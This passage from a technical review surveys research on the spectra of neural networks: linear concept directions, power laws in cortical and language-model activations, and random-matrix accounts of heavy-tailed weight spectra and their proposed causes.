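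Depth makes the targets more important. With L hidden layers, equally strong weights in each layer and the other assumptions unchanged, the final interaction ratio in the last hidden layer is

ν_x^(1/(L+1)) · ν_y^(L/(L+1)).

For ν_x = 1 and ν_y = 0.04, the similarity rises from 0.67 with one hidden layer to 0.88 with six. The ReLU instead makes the inputs more important. Yang and colleagues consider very wide two-layer ReLU networks whose targets have equally strong shape and color effects and no interaction. They find perfect alignment before the ReLU only when ν_x is at most 1. Inputs at right angles to one another have ν_x = 1, so this bound agrees with the condition Wang and colleagues found by studying the minimum of the loss.

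In experiments with image-recognition networks that learned shape and color, larger initial weights lowered the peak alignment and greater depth raised the final alignment, as the theory predicts. Yang and colleagues also prove that certain nonlinear functions, including the ReLU, cannot increase positive alignment in their infinitely wide model. When they removed the nonlinearity from the block just before the final representation in the language model Gemma 4 E2B, alignment increased for all 18 concepts that distinguish two languages, and linear probes became about one percentage point more accurate on average. This result supports the claim about nonlinearities, but the proof does not cover Gemma's nonlinearity, and the experiment does not test how Gemma's directions formed during training.

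### What the objective and frequency explain

The training objective best explains why concepts can be read linearly at all. A softmax makes the log-odds between two tokens linear in the final representation, so a linear probe there can read any distinction the model uses to choose between them. This holds for any text and any optimizer. The objective does not guarantee that a concept has parallel directions in different contexts, which also depends on interactions in the data, the preference for small weights and the length of training. It also does not guarantee a linear representation in the middle layers or for a concept that does not affect the next token.

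The frequency of facts in the training data helps predict which factual relations become linear. The training objective cannot predict this, because it is the same for every relation. Frequent facts contribute to more training steps, so a shared linear rule may have more opportunity to form. But frequency must do more than help the model learn the facts, because OLMo names most constellations correctly without a consistently linear relation. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts. Graph experiments by Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest one possibility, since their networks could store the same facts in either a lookup table or an organized geometry.

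## Power laws in the variance of activations

Researchers can use photographs to test whether the spectrum of variance in activations comes from the spectrum of the inputs. Neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so broad patterns of light and dark account for most of the variance between photographs. The variance falls as a power law as the patterns get finer. If a visual system passed this spectrum on unchanged, its activity would also follow a power law, with an exponent set by the images.

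### Mouse visual cortex and whitened images

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues tested this idea in awake mice. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. Each mouse saw about 2,800 photographs twice.

A neuron's response varies each time the same photograph is shown, and this noise adds variance that does not come from the images. But the noise in one showing is unrelated to the noise in another, so the covariance between the responses to two showings reflects only the images. The researchers used cross-validated principal component analysis, which relies on this fact to estimate how much variance the images cause along each direction. Over ranks 11 to 500, the estimates fell with a rank exponent close to 1.

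The researchers then showed the mice whitened photographs. Whitening rescales the patterns that make up the images so that they all have the same variance, which makes the pixel spectrum flat, with an exponent of 0. If the cortex's exponent came from its inputs, the neural spectrum should have flattened too. The same should happen in a network of untrained random features, which passes on its inputs' exponent. But the neural spectrum kept its power law, and Stringer and colleagues concluded that this power law does not come from the one in natural images.

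Similar spectra appear in other species. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, found an exponent close to 1 in macaques, though from only 166 neurons. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, report a power law in humans.

### Why a smooth code needs a steep spectrum

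If the exponent does not come from the images' spectrum, it may be near 1 because of a compromise between efficiency and smoothness, as Stringer and colleagues proposed. A population of neurons can carry the most information when its activity varies equally in every direction, which gives a flat spectrum. But a smooth code, in which a small change in the image causes only a small change in the activity, requires a spectrum that falls quickly enough.

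The required exponent depends on how many dimensions the stimuli have. Suppose that they vary in only one, such as the angle of a striped pattern, and that the activity along the k-th principal direction goes up and down about k times as the angle changes. A wave with more cycles has steeper slopes, so a small turn of the stripes changes the activity along direction k by a squared amount proportional to k²λ_k. With λ_k = k^(−a), the squared change over all directions is proportional to

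Σ_k k²·k^(−a).

This sum stays finite as the number of directions grows only if *a* is greater than 3. With *a* = 2, every direction would contribute equally, so the fine details of the code would dominate its response to a tiny change in the stimulus.

With d dimensions, there are many more slow waves to use. The number of waves with at most f cycles grows as f^d, so the k-th direction needs only about k^(1/d) cycles. The sum becomes

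Σ_k k^(2/d)·k^(−a),

which is finite only if

a > 1 + 2/d.

Photographs vary in so many ways that 2/d is close to zero, so the limit is near 1. An exponent just above this limit would make the code about as efficient as it can be while remaining smooth.

The theory predicts steeper spectra for simpler stimuli. To test this, Stringer and colleagues reduced their photographs to combinations of eight or four basic patterns. The exponent rose to 1.49 with eight dimensions and 1.65 with four, above the theoretical minimums of 1.25 and 1.5. The neural spectrum therefore depends on the number of dimensions in the data, but it does not reproduce the data's own spectrum. However, the theory sets only a minimum exponent and does not explain how learning, development or evolution would bring the cortex close to it.

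### A spectrum with two slopes

The exponent of 1 was partly a product of the method. The preprint *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) points out that cross-validated principal component analysis chooses its directions from signal and noise together. A direction with strong noise can therefore rank high even if the images cause little variance along it. In the paper's simulations of recordings with a known power law, the method consistently underestimated the exponent.

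Their own method estimates the average of the eigenvalues, of their squares, of their cubes and so on, and then looks for a spectrum that would produce these averages, so it doesn't need to identify the directions. In simulations, the method recovered the correct exponent.

Pospisil and Pillow applied the newer method to seven of the original recordings of responses to natural photographs. No single power law matched the averages, but a broken power law, with an exponent of about 0.5 over the first ten directions and about 1.2 after that, fitted much better. The older method had given an average exponent of 1.01. Under the new fit, 357 directions account for 75% of the variance caused by the images, compared with 902 under a power law with exponent 1. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), also finds a broken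 power law and a lower-dimensional representation than earlier work had suggested.

The reanalysis is consistent with a smooth code. The limit applies to the tail of the spectrum, so an exponent of 0.5 over ten directions does not violate it, and a tail exponent of 1.2 easily satisfies it. But the compromise between efficiency and smoothness explained why the exponent should be almost exactly 1, which is not the exponent of either part of the spectrum.

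Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise might explain the shape instead. They cite an older theory in which the most efficient linear code flattens the spectrum when its inputs contain little noise. When the inputs contain a lot of noise, the code averages over them, which makes the spectrum steep. Pospisil and Pillow leave open whether this accounts for the two slopes. Nakamuta and Teramae take the broken power law as support for their use of different exponents at different ranks. However, the exponent in their fully trained linear network can at most double with rank, and the increase from 0.5 to 1.2 is slightly more than double.

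The whitening result is less vulnerable to this criticism. The older method makes spectra look flatter than they are. If the same bias affects responses to whitened images, correcting it would move the neural exponent further from the images' exponent, which is 0.

### Spectra that spread and contract during training

Artificial networks let researchers follow the spectrum through training. In 2022, Ghosh and colleagues studied power laws in computer-vision networks, and Agrawal and colleagues used the exponent to assess representations learned without labels. Li and colleagues later applied the same measure to language models. Comparing the exponent with that of the input is less direct for language models than for image models, because a sequence of tokens has no brightness and no obvious covariance.

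They analyzed saved copies of OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters and Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion. For each copy, they computed the spectrum of the final layer from 15,000 web texts. Besides the rank exponent, they calculated the effective rank, which measures how many directions the representation uses. If p_i is the share of the total variance along direction i, the effective rank is

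exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i).

The effective rank is 100 if 100 directions have equal variance, and about 1.4 if there are two directions and one has 90% of the variance. A steeper spectrum usually has a lower effective rank.

Although the training loss fell almost steadily, the effective rank went down, up and down again:

- During the first steps, while the learning rate was still rising, the representations collapsed onto a few directions. The models produced repetitive text with little relation to the prompt.
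- The representations then spread out until the effective rank was two to three times as high, and the exponent fell.
- Later they contracted. Variance became more concentrated in the leading directions, and the exponent rose.

The pattern appeared in both families of models, in the intermediate layers, and with different numbers and lengths of texts. OLMo-2 7B went through further expansion and contraction late in training. Since the same texts produced different exponents at different times, the exponent cannot simply reflect a fixed statistic of those texts.

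The phases also coincided with changes in what the models had learned. Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models' predictions with those of a lookup method, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and counts what followed it there. These stretches were usually only a few tokens long. Agreement with the lookup method rose during the phase when the representations spread out, reaching its peak near the end of that phase. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came afterward, during the contraction.

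The long tail of the spectrum contains information that OLMo-2 7B needs to answer questions correctly. Removing the top ten directions lowered the model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions only from 97.0% to 96.6%, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A theory of the spectrum therefore has to explain more than its largest eigenvalues.

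Training after pretraining changed the spectrum again. In Tülu 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model, the effective rank rose during training on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, and fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. The objective and the data both changed between these stages, so the comparison does not show which caused the changes in rank.

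### A small model of expansion and contraction

To find out what might cause the phases in pretraining, Li and colleagues studied a linear network that assigns inputs to classes, which stand in for tokens. The representation in this model contracts only if token frequencies are unequal, dimensions are scarce and the loss is cross-entropy. The frequent classes produce most of the error at first, so the network separates them early. The representation then expands as the network becomes more confident about them. By the time it learns the rare classes, the network has no unused dimensions left, so it encodes them along directions already in use.

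The directions in use do not share this growth equally. If the two layers start out balanced, the i-th singular value σ_i of the representation changes at the rate

dσ_i/dt = g_i·σ_i,

where g_i depends on the errors that remain along that direction. The same error therefore causes a larger change along a direction that is already large. This is not enough to cause contraction, because if all the g_i were equal, every direction would grow by the same factor and the effective rank would stay the same. It falls only if the leading direction also grows faster in proportion to its size. In the simulation, this began after about 200 steps, as the rare classes separated.

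In the control experiments, the contraction disappeared when the network had three dimensions for four classes. Three dimensions are enough to give four classes any set of probabilities, because adding the same constant to every class's score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A language model with a few thousand dimensions and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is much more constrained.

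The inputs to this small model are orthogonal and have the same length, so, like whitened images, they have no power-law spectrum that could carry over to the representation. The unequal variance must therefore come from the class frequencies and the way the network learns.

It explains language models less well. It reproduces a rise and fall in effective rank but not a power law with a particular exponent, and real texts do resemble one another. Li and colleagues did not retrain a language model with equalized token frequencies, and they describe their findings as mainly correlational.

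### What whitening rules out

Whitening removes only the second-order statistics of the images, which are the variances of pixels and the correlations between pairs of pixels. Natural images also have other structure, such as edges. An edge forms where waves of many widths line up, and whitening changes the strength of the waves without moving them. The outlines of objects therefore remain visible in a whitened photograph.

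A nonlinear network can turn this remaining structure into unequal variance. Suppose two filters are applied to patches of an image. Both output 0 on the half of the patches that are blank. On the other half, each independently outputs 1 or −1 at random. The outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so their spectrum is flat. If the network squares them, they are either both 1 or both 0, and all the variance lies along one direction. Standard models of some neurons in the visual cortex include squaring. Pospisil and Pillow found that a weighted sum of pixels could predict, on average, less than a quarter of the image-driven variance in a neuron's responses, so most of that variance may depend on nonlinear processing.

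The experiment also changed only the images that the mice saw during the recordings. Their visual systems had evolved and developed with ordinary, unwhitened scenes. In the two-layer linear model, inputs with equal variance can still produce a power law if learning has built one into the weights. If earlier experience shaped the mice's neural connections in this way, the spectrum could still come from the statistics of natural scenes. It could also come from the connections themselves, without any influence from images. Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*, found that the spectrum of spontaneous activity in mice resembles that of suitably scaled random networks.

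Whitening therefore refutes the claim that the neural exponent comes from the pixel covariance of the images shown, and Stringer and colleagues concluded no more than that from it. The exponent could still come from higher-order statistics or from the scenes that shaped the visual system. Training an artificial network only on whitened images would remove the pixel covariance from its training data too, but any remaining power law could still come from the edges that remain in whitened images.

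## How training changes the spectra of weight matrices

The weights of an artificial network, unlike a mouse's neural connections, begin as random numbers that researchers generate, so researchers know what a weight matrix looks like before any data affect it.

The spectrum of a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, consists of the M eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. These are the squared singular values of W divided by N. A large eigenvalue means the layer strongly amplifies inputs along one direction. Calculating the spectrum of weights requires no inputs to the network, unlike calculating the spectrum of activations.

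### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Suppose the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², and let Q = N/M. For large matrices, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives the density of eigenvalues at λ as

ρ(λ) = Q·√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²λ)

between the two edges

λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)²,

and zero outside them. A matrix with four times as many rows as columns and σ² = 1 has edges at (1 − ½)² = 0.25 and (1 + ½)² = 2.25. The largest eigenvalue is nine times the smallest, although every entry has the same variance. For a matrix of 1,600 by 400, the largest eigenvalue typically differs from the upper edge by only about 0.02, so an eigenvalue of 3 would be strong evidence that the entries are not independent.

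A weak learned pattern can remain hidden, however. Suppose training adds a pattern that acts on a single direction and would have eigenvalue s on its own. With σ² = 1, it produces an eigenvalue outside the random range only if s exceeds 1/√Q. The largest eigenvalue is then

(1/Q + s)(1 + 1/s).

When Q = 4, the threshold is 0.5. A pattern with s = 0.4 leaves the largest eigenvalue at the edge, while s = 1 moves it to 2.5 and s = 4 to about 5.3. A layer may therefore have learned something even if its spectrum follows the Marchenko-Pastur law.

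### From a random bulk to a long tail

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) compared this law with the spectra of trained networks. In LeNet5, a small 1990s network that they retrained on handwritten digits, the law fitted most of one layer's eigenvalues, up to an edge near 3.5, and a few outliers lay between about 5 and 25. In AlexNet, a much larger image-recognition network from 2012, they found no clear edge in the layers they examined, and the eigenvalues continued into a long tail.

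They sorted such spectra into five phases, plus rank collapse as a sixth. They then produced the phases in a small version of AlexNet by changing the batch size, the number of training examples per update. The table gives the results for a layer with a 4,096 by 384 matrix.

| Phase | Spectrum | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko-Pastur law fits all the eigenvalues | 250 or more |
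| Bleeding-out | Some eigenvalues lie just above the upper edge | 100 |
| Bulk plus spikes | A few eigenvalues lie far above the edge, and the law fits the rest | 32 and 16 |
| Bulk decay | The edge blurs into a tail | Between 16 and 2 |
| Heavy-tailed | No edge separates the bulk from the tail | 2 |
| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues are zero | Required an extreme penalty on large weights |

There is limited evidence that every network passes through these phases in sequence during training. With a batch size of 16, this layer moved from random-like to bulk plus spikes within a few passes through the data and then changed little. Martin and Mahoney obtained the large networks already trained, so they could not observe the earlier spectra, and they present the full sequence for a modern network as hypothetical. *Diffract* has since followed language models from random spectra to power-law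 tails, which supports the beginning and end of the sequence.

The batch-size experiment used the same images throughout (CIFAR-10), with ten training runs at each batch size. The shape of the spectrum therefore cannot be a simple copy of a statistic of the images. But batch size also affects how much a network is trained, since each pass through the data contains 250 times as many updates at a batch size of 2 as at 500. At batch sizes above about 100, the networks also fitted their training images less well. Some of the difference between the spectra may therefore come from how far training had progressed. A smaller layer in the same network showed only four of the five main phases.

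### Heavy-tailed eigenvalues without heavy-tailed entries

A weight matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without having a few enormous weights. For example, if a 1,600 by 400 matrix contains only 1s and −1s with random, independent signs, its eigenvalues lie between about 0.25 and 2.25. If all the signs are positive, one eigenvalue is 400 and the others are zero. The entries have the same size in both matrices, so the difference comes entirely from the pattern of signs.

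Researchers can separate the two effects in a trained network by shuffling the entries of a weight matrix, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. When Martin and Mahoney shuffled a trained layer of the small AlexNet, its spectrum returned to the Marchenko-Pastur law. That layer was in the bulk-plus-spikes phase, so the result shows that its outliers came from correlations between weights.

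Martin and Mahoney model heavier tails with random matrices that have heavy-tailed entries, without claiming that the real weights have such entries. If the probability of an entry of size x falls as x^(−1−μ), with μ between 0 and 4, the spectral density of a very large matrix has a power-law tail with exponent 1 + μ/2. The last layer of AlexNet has a spectrum much like that of a random matrix of the same shape with μ = 2.5. The formula gives an exponent of 2.25 for that μ, but a direct fit to the AlexNet layer gives 3.02. Martin and Mahoney warn that the limited size of real matrices distorts fitted exponents considerably in this range.

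They interpret the long tails as a form of regularization, which is anything that helps a network perform well on new data, usually by limiting how closely it fits accidental details. Engineers often add it deliberately, for example by penalizing large weights, but in self-regularization it arises from training itself. A threshold can separate learned structure from noise when a spectrum has a bulk and spikes, but not in heavy-tailed self-regularization, because the weights contain correlations of every strength.

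On this account, small batches let training pick up fine correlations in the data that averaging over many examples would hide. Test accuracy in the small AlexNet did generally rise as the batch size fell. If the account is right, the training procedure determines how much of the data's structure enters the weights, but it is only one proposed explanation of the tails.

### Predicting quality from the weights alone

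If heavy tails reflect successful learning, researchers might be able to judge how good a model is from its weights, without test data. This would be useful for models whose developers do not release their training data. Martin and Mahoney (2019) mention in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, a shorter version of their study, that the theory had already led to a measure that predicts trends in test accuracy.

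*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes the main follow-up. In 2021, Martin and colleagues found that several measures, averaged over a network's layers, strongly predicted the quality of image models within groups of related models. One measure multiplied the fitted exponent by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. Others, such as the sum of the eigenvalues, did not use the exponent. Good predictions from weights are therefore not always evidence that the exponent matters.

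The preprint derives a different measure, the Bayes free energy, from a simplified model of training. It requires only the last layer's weights. Let A be the ordinary average of the layer's eigenvalues and G their geometric mean, the m-th root of the product of all m eigenvalues. With the best choice of a scale parameter λ (here a setting, not an eigenvalue), the free energy equals a constant plus

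½·ln(A/G).

If a layer's two eigenvalues both equal 1, this term is zero. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, the average is still 1 but the geometric mean is about 0.44, so the term is about 0.42. Models with lower free energy should be better.

Wilson and colleagues compared free energy with test accuracy in three collections of trained models:

- Among image models from the public torchvision library, the rank correlation with accuracy on ImageNet was −0.71.
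- Among six Pythia language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation with accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was −0.66.
- Among six Qwen3.5 language models, with 2 to 397 billion parameters, the correlation with accuracy on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions was −0.77.

For image models, these correlations were much stronger than those of the older heavy-tail measures. The correlations for language models are weaker evidence than they appear, because with only six models, a rank correlation must reach an absolute value of about 0.89 to pass the usual 5% significance test. The models in each family also differ in size, and the version of the free energy used for them is not directly comparable between models with different last-layer widths. Neither the free energy nor the older measures predicted accuracy for vision transformers, or for image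 models that randomly switch off neurons before the last layer during training.

The free energy also does not measure the tail exponent. With the best scale parameter, it is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, which is the opposite of a heavy tail. It also depends strongly on the smallest eigenvalues, because a single value near zero can greatly reduce the geometric mean. The correlations therefore do not show that models with heavier tails are better.

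To connect free energy with the tails of the spectrum, Wilson and colleagues assume that the spectrum belongs to a family of distributions that Hodgkinson and colleagues introduced. One parameter, κ, affects the shape of the spectrum, and another, β, sets its scale. They call the ratio κ/β heaviness. For a given κ, the free energy has a minimum at one value of heaviness, so a spectrum can be too heavy as well as too light.

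They also followed individual networks through training, and the free energy tracked the test loss with correlations above 0.9. But they set λ using the weights from the point in training with the lowest test error. If the shape of the spectrum stays the same and only its scale changes, this choice alone puts the minimum of the free energy at that point. When they recalculated λ at each stage for the image networks, the correlation was poor. Engineers therefore cannot yet use the method to decide, without test data, when to stop training an image network.

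### How much of a trained matrix still looks random

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) argue that most of a trained weight matrix remains random. They examined networks they trained on CIFAR-10 and pretrained versions of the image-recognition networks AlexNet and VGG.

Their first test concerns the gaps between neighboring singular values. In a random matrix, two singular values are rarely very close together. After rescaling the gaps so that their average is 1, the probability density of a gap of size s is approximately

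(πs/2)·exp(−πs²/4).

This formula holds for many kinds of random matrix, including ones whose overall spectra do not follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. The gaps were consistent with the formula in all the trained layers that Thamm and colleagues tested this way.

Thamm and colleagues also tested the singular vectors, the directions that belong to the singular values. The entries of a random vector should follow a normal distribution. The test could not reject this hypothesis for most of the vectors, but it rejected it for those with the largest singular values. Thamm and colleagues conclude that these few directions contain most of what the network has learned about the images.

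Passing a test for randomness does not rule out learned information, as they acknowledge. If a network learns to copy a network with random weights perfectly, its weights will also look random, even though training determined all of them. They found a less extreme example in a network trained in the lazy regime. Its second hidden layer kept an almost unchanged Marchenko-Pastur spectrum and singular vectors that looked random. Yet restoring that layer's initial weights lowered test accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%, so training had stored something useful there. Subtracting the initial weights from the trained ones revealed a few learned directions that the much larger random part had hidden.

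The results on gaps are consistent with the observation that AlexNet's spectrum departs from the Marchenko-Pastur law, because the gaps concern local spacing and the law describes the spectrum's overall shape. The two groups disagree about where the learned information lies. Thamm and colleagues place it mainly in a few large singular values above a random bulk, while Martin and Mahoney describe a heavy-tailed phase in which it extends across the spectrum without a clear boundary.

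### Whether the tails are power laws

Martin and Mahoney fitted density exponents to more than 100 layers of pretrained image and language networks. Over 80% of the exponents were between 2 and 4, equivalent to rank exponents between 1 and about 0.33. For the image models, they compared a power law with an exponential, a stretched exponential, a lognormal distribution and a truncated power law, which is a power law multiplied by an exponential cutoff. The best fit was always either the ordinary or the truncated power law.

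But the best of several candidate distributions can still fit poorly, so Thamm and colleagues tested whether a power law describes the tail at all. If it does, plotting the number of eigenvalues larger than λ against λ on logarithmic axes should give a straight line throughout the tail. The Hill estimator measures the slope of this line locally, so a plot of its estimates should have a flat stretch if the tail follows a true power law.

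They found no such stretch in AlexNet or in two smaller networks. In the last layer of VGG19, the slope corresponded to a density exponent of about 2 among moderately large eigenvalues and about 3 among the largest. A separate significance test gave similar results. It rejected a power law for AlexNet's second fully connected layer, where Martin and Mahoney had reported a power law with exponent 2.25 as the best fit. It narrowly failed to reject a power law for VGG19, though a truncated power law fitted better, as Martin and Mahoney had also found. The test rejected a power law in six of eight further cases.

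A rejected power law may still be a useful approximation, especially since a matrix with thousands of eigenvalues can reveal small departures from it. Thamm and colleagues accept the fitted exponent as a rough way to compare spectra, but not as a genuine property of the tail. More recent work on heavy tails does not require a strict power law. Wilson and colleagues use a distribution whose density eventually falls exponentially.

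Both sides agree that training produces eigenvalues too large for a random matrix, and that these carry learned information. A universal exponent has much less support. In the image models Martin and Mahoney examined, the fitted values ranged from 1.95 to 5.26, with the two highest from InceptionV3, which they regard as unusual. In the theory of Wilson and colleagues, the best tail heaviness depends on the proportions of the matrix and on λ, so it varies between networks.

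It is harder to test whether a weight matrix's spectrum comes from the data when the exponent is not stable. In VGG19, the two density exponents correspond to rank exponents of about 1 among the moderately large eigenvalues and 0.5 among the largest. A data statistic with a rank exponent of 1 would match only the moderately large eigenvalues.

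## What makes weight spectra heavy-tailed

Random initial weights have no heavy tail, so training must create one. The shape of the tail could still come from the data, because training fits the weights to the data's structure. Researchers have proposed five causes: a power law in the covariance of the data, noise in the gradients, large training steps, a power law in the target, and structure in the trained features.

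### Power law in, power law out

Hodgkinson and colleagues give conditions under which a power law in the data passes unchanged into a network's features. They write the trained feature matrix, which might contain the inner products between the activations for each pair of training examples, as

M = Σ^(1/2)·M₀·Σ^(1/2).

Σ is the covariance of the data, and M₀ is the feature matrix the network would have if the data were isotropic, meaning equally variable in every direction. Suppose the share of Σ's eigenvalues above z falls as z^(−b), which corresponds to a rank exponent of 1/b and a density exponent of 1 + b. If M₀ has a sufficiently light tail, the share of M's eigenvalues above z also falls as z^(−b).

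The reason is easiest to see when both matrices are diagonal and their eigenvalues are independent. Each eigenvalue of M is then a product s·x, with s from Σ and x from M₀. For a given x, the product exceeds z when s exceeds z/x. This happens with probability x^b·z^(−b). Averaging over x changes the constant in front of z^(−b) but not the exponent. Hodgkinson and colleagues call this "power-law in, power-law out".

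If this were the only source of heavy tails, the architecture could affect only the constant, not the exponent. Hodgkinson and colleagues object that measured exponents differ between architectures. In Martin and Mahoney's fits to AlexNet, they even differ between layers.

Even if these tails are power laws, the objection is weaker than it looks, because the result concerns features and the exponents were measured on weights. In a separate result for the weights of the last layer, the limiting spectrum does not depend on Σ. "Data" also has a narrow meaning here, because in the model of the last hidden layer Σ contains the inner products between the training labels, not between the inputs. The differing exponents are therefore evidence against a looser claim, that the power law in the weights comes from the dataset whatever the architecture.

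### Gradient noise and repeated multiplication

In ordinary training, each step uses a random batch of examples, so the gradient is noisy. Consider a network with a single weight w that predicts y as w·x. With squared error and learning rate η, a step on one example replaces w by

(1 − ηx²)·w + ηxy.

The step multiplies the old weight by a random factor and then adds a random term. Most examples shrink the weight, but an example with ηx² above 2 enlarges it.

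The probabilist Harry Kesten showed in 1973 that processes of this kind can produce power laws. Suppose the factor multiplying the weight is 2 with probability 1/3 and ½ with probability 2/3, while the added term keeps the weight from shrinking to zero. The probability that doublings ever outnumber halvings by n is (1/2)^n. Since n extra doublings multiply the weight by z = 2^n, the probability of a weight above z falls roughly as 1/z. If the probability of doubling is only 1/5 and that of halving is 4/5, (1/2)^n becomes (1/4)^n, and the tail falls as 1/z². Larger learning rates and smaller batches make the factor more variable, so they should produce heavier tails.

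*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows that multiplicative noise can make the weights heavy-tailed, and that the tail exponent depends on the optimizer's settings as observations of trained networks suggest. It does not establish whether the spectrum also becomes heavy-tailed.

Kesten's mechanism fits trained networks poorly on this point. Hodgkinson and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of trained weight matrices have heavy tails but the individual entries do not. Martin and Mahoney's shuffling experiment also points to correlations between entries, although the layer they shuffled had only a few outlying eigenvalues and no heavy tail. Hodgkinson and colleagues add that Kesten's mechanism, as studied so far, seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic.

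Noise could instead act on the singular values without creating large entries. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, describe weight updates as a process in which eigenvalues move randomly and repel one another. The ratio of learning rate to batch size sets the amount of randomness. Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, derive the corresponding equation for singular values under noise that is equally strong in every direction. The noise pushes the k-th singular value at a rate that includes the sum

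Σ_{j≠k} σ_k / (σ_k² − σ_j²).

If σ_j is just below σ_k, its term is large and positive and moves σ_k up, while the matching term in the equation for σ_j moves σ_j down. This spreads out the spectrum.

Repulsion does not by itself produce a power law. When Olsen and colleagues add a simplified force from the loss, the singular values of an m by n matrix settle into a density proportional to

σ^((m−n+1)/2)·exp(−cσ²),

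where c is a positive constant. They describe this as a distribution with power-law tails. But when m is at least n, the power of σ increases with σ, so the decline comes entirely from the exponential, which falls faster than any power law. In an image-recognition network, their equation tracked the eight largest singular values well until about batch 300 of 800, when the tail began to form. The predicted tail also contained far fewer eigenvalues than the real one. They suspect that real gradient noise, which is stronger in some directions than in others, accounts for the difference.

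### Heavy tails from full-batch training

*From Spikes to Heavy Tails* (Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that weight spectra can become heavy-tailed even when every step is computed from the whole training set. This removes gradient noise, so the noise is not necessary for heavy tails.

The inputs had 1,000 independent coordinates with equal variance. The label was a smooth function of the input's position along one direction, plus a small random error. The network had 1,500 hidden neurons, and only its first layer's weights changed during these steps. Neither the inputs nor the labels contained a power law.

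With ordinary gradient descent, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 left the spectrum almost unchanged. One step at a learning rate of 2,000 produced a spike (a single eigenvalue outside the random range). After ten such steps, the spectrum had a heavy tail.

Adam needed much smaller learning rates. Its first step essentially uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it changes every weight by the same amount. Here the gradient is close to a rank-one matrix, so its signs form a regular pattern. If the pattern were perfectly regular, the 1,500 by 1,000 matrix of signs would have one nonzero singular value, √(1,500 × 1,000), or about 1,225. The largest singular value of the initial weights is only about 70, so even a tenth of 1,225 would stand out.

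The heavy tail appeared much sooner when Adam's learning rate was higher. It took ten steps at a learning rate of 1, 10,000 at 0.1, and about a million at 0.01, where the first step produced no spike. At 0.2, the researchers saw the intermediate stages: a spike after one step, a spreading bulk by the fifth, and the beginning of a heavy tail by the fiftieth. Their theorem explains when Adam's first step can produce the spike, but the evidence for the later stages is experimental.

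Full-batch Adam also produced heavy tails within ten steps in some layers of two larger image-recognition networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. Those networks learned from real images, so the covariance of the data may have contributed to the heavy tails, which it could not have done in the artificial task.

Gradient noise can still matter when present. Hodgkinson and colleagues repeated Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment on a similar network and trained every copy to a loss below 0.01. The spectra still ranged from Marchenko-Pastur to heavy-tailed, so the poorer fit of large-batch networks does not explain the effect of batch size. The number of updates might.

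### From a spike to a tail

Zongmin Liu, one of Kothapalli's co-authors, has since measured how long the change takes. In a preprint, Liu (2026), in *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, analyzes 330 full-batch runs on a similar task. A run counts as heavy-tailed once it passes several tests together, including limits on the fitted exponent and on how much of the tail's mass lies in the largest eigenvalues. Let Δ be the distance between the spike and the edge of the random range after the first step, and d the number of input coordinates. Among runs that developed a tail, the number of steps was roughly proportional to

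Δ^(−0.63)·d^(0.77).

Doubling the distance shortens the wait by about 35%, while doubling the dimension lengthens it by about 71%. The formula accounts for 68% of the variation.

Liu also proves that Adam's update rule does not guarantee a tail. Suppose the gradient at every step is a multiple of the same single-direction matrix. In the limit where Adam's update depends only on the signs of the gradient's entries, every update is also a multiple of one single-direction matrix, though its entries differ from the gradient's. The spike can then grow without spreading into a tail. A tail therefore requires gradients that change direction during training, and these depend on the data as well as the optimizer. Liu shows that a suitable amount of spreading would lead to the formula, but does not derive the spreading from the training task.

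The choice of optimizer may also matter more than the first experiments suggested. In Liu's runs, Adam and a variant with weak weight decay produced heavy tails, but ordinary gradient descent did not at any setting tested, even when it produced a spike. Kothapalli and colleagues reported a heavy tail from gradient descent at a learning rate of 2,000. The results may differ because of the settings or because Liu used a stricter criterion, so the evidence for heavy tails is firmer for Adam than for gradient descent.

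The heavy tail also reflects the target and is not just a by-product of large steps. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022), the target depends on several directions, and the heavy-tailed part of the spectrum aligns with them after training. When there were five such directions, the trained weights had five outliers as well as a heavy-tailed bulk.

In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) study one large gradient step, again with isotropic inputs and a target that depends on one direction. The step adds a single spike to the weights, and they prove that this spike changes the whole spectrum of the activations after the nonlinearity and lengthens its tail. Learning can therefore lengthen a tail without a power law in the data, though this result concerns activations and does not show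 that the longer tail is a power law.

### Recovering a power-law target

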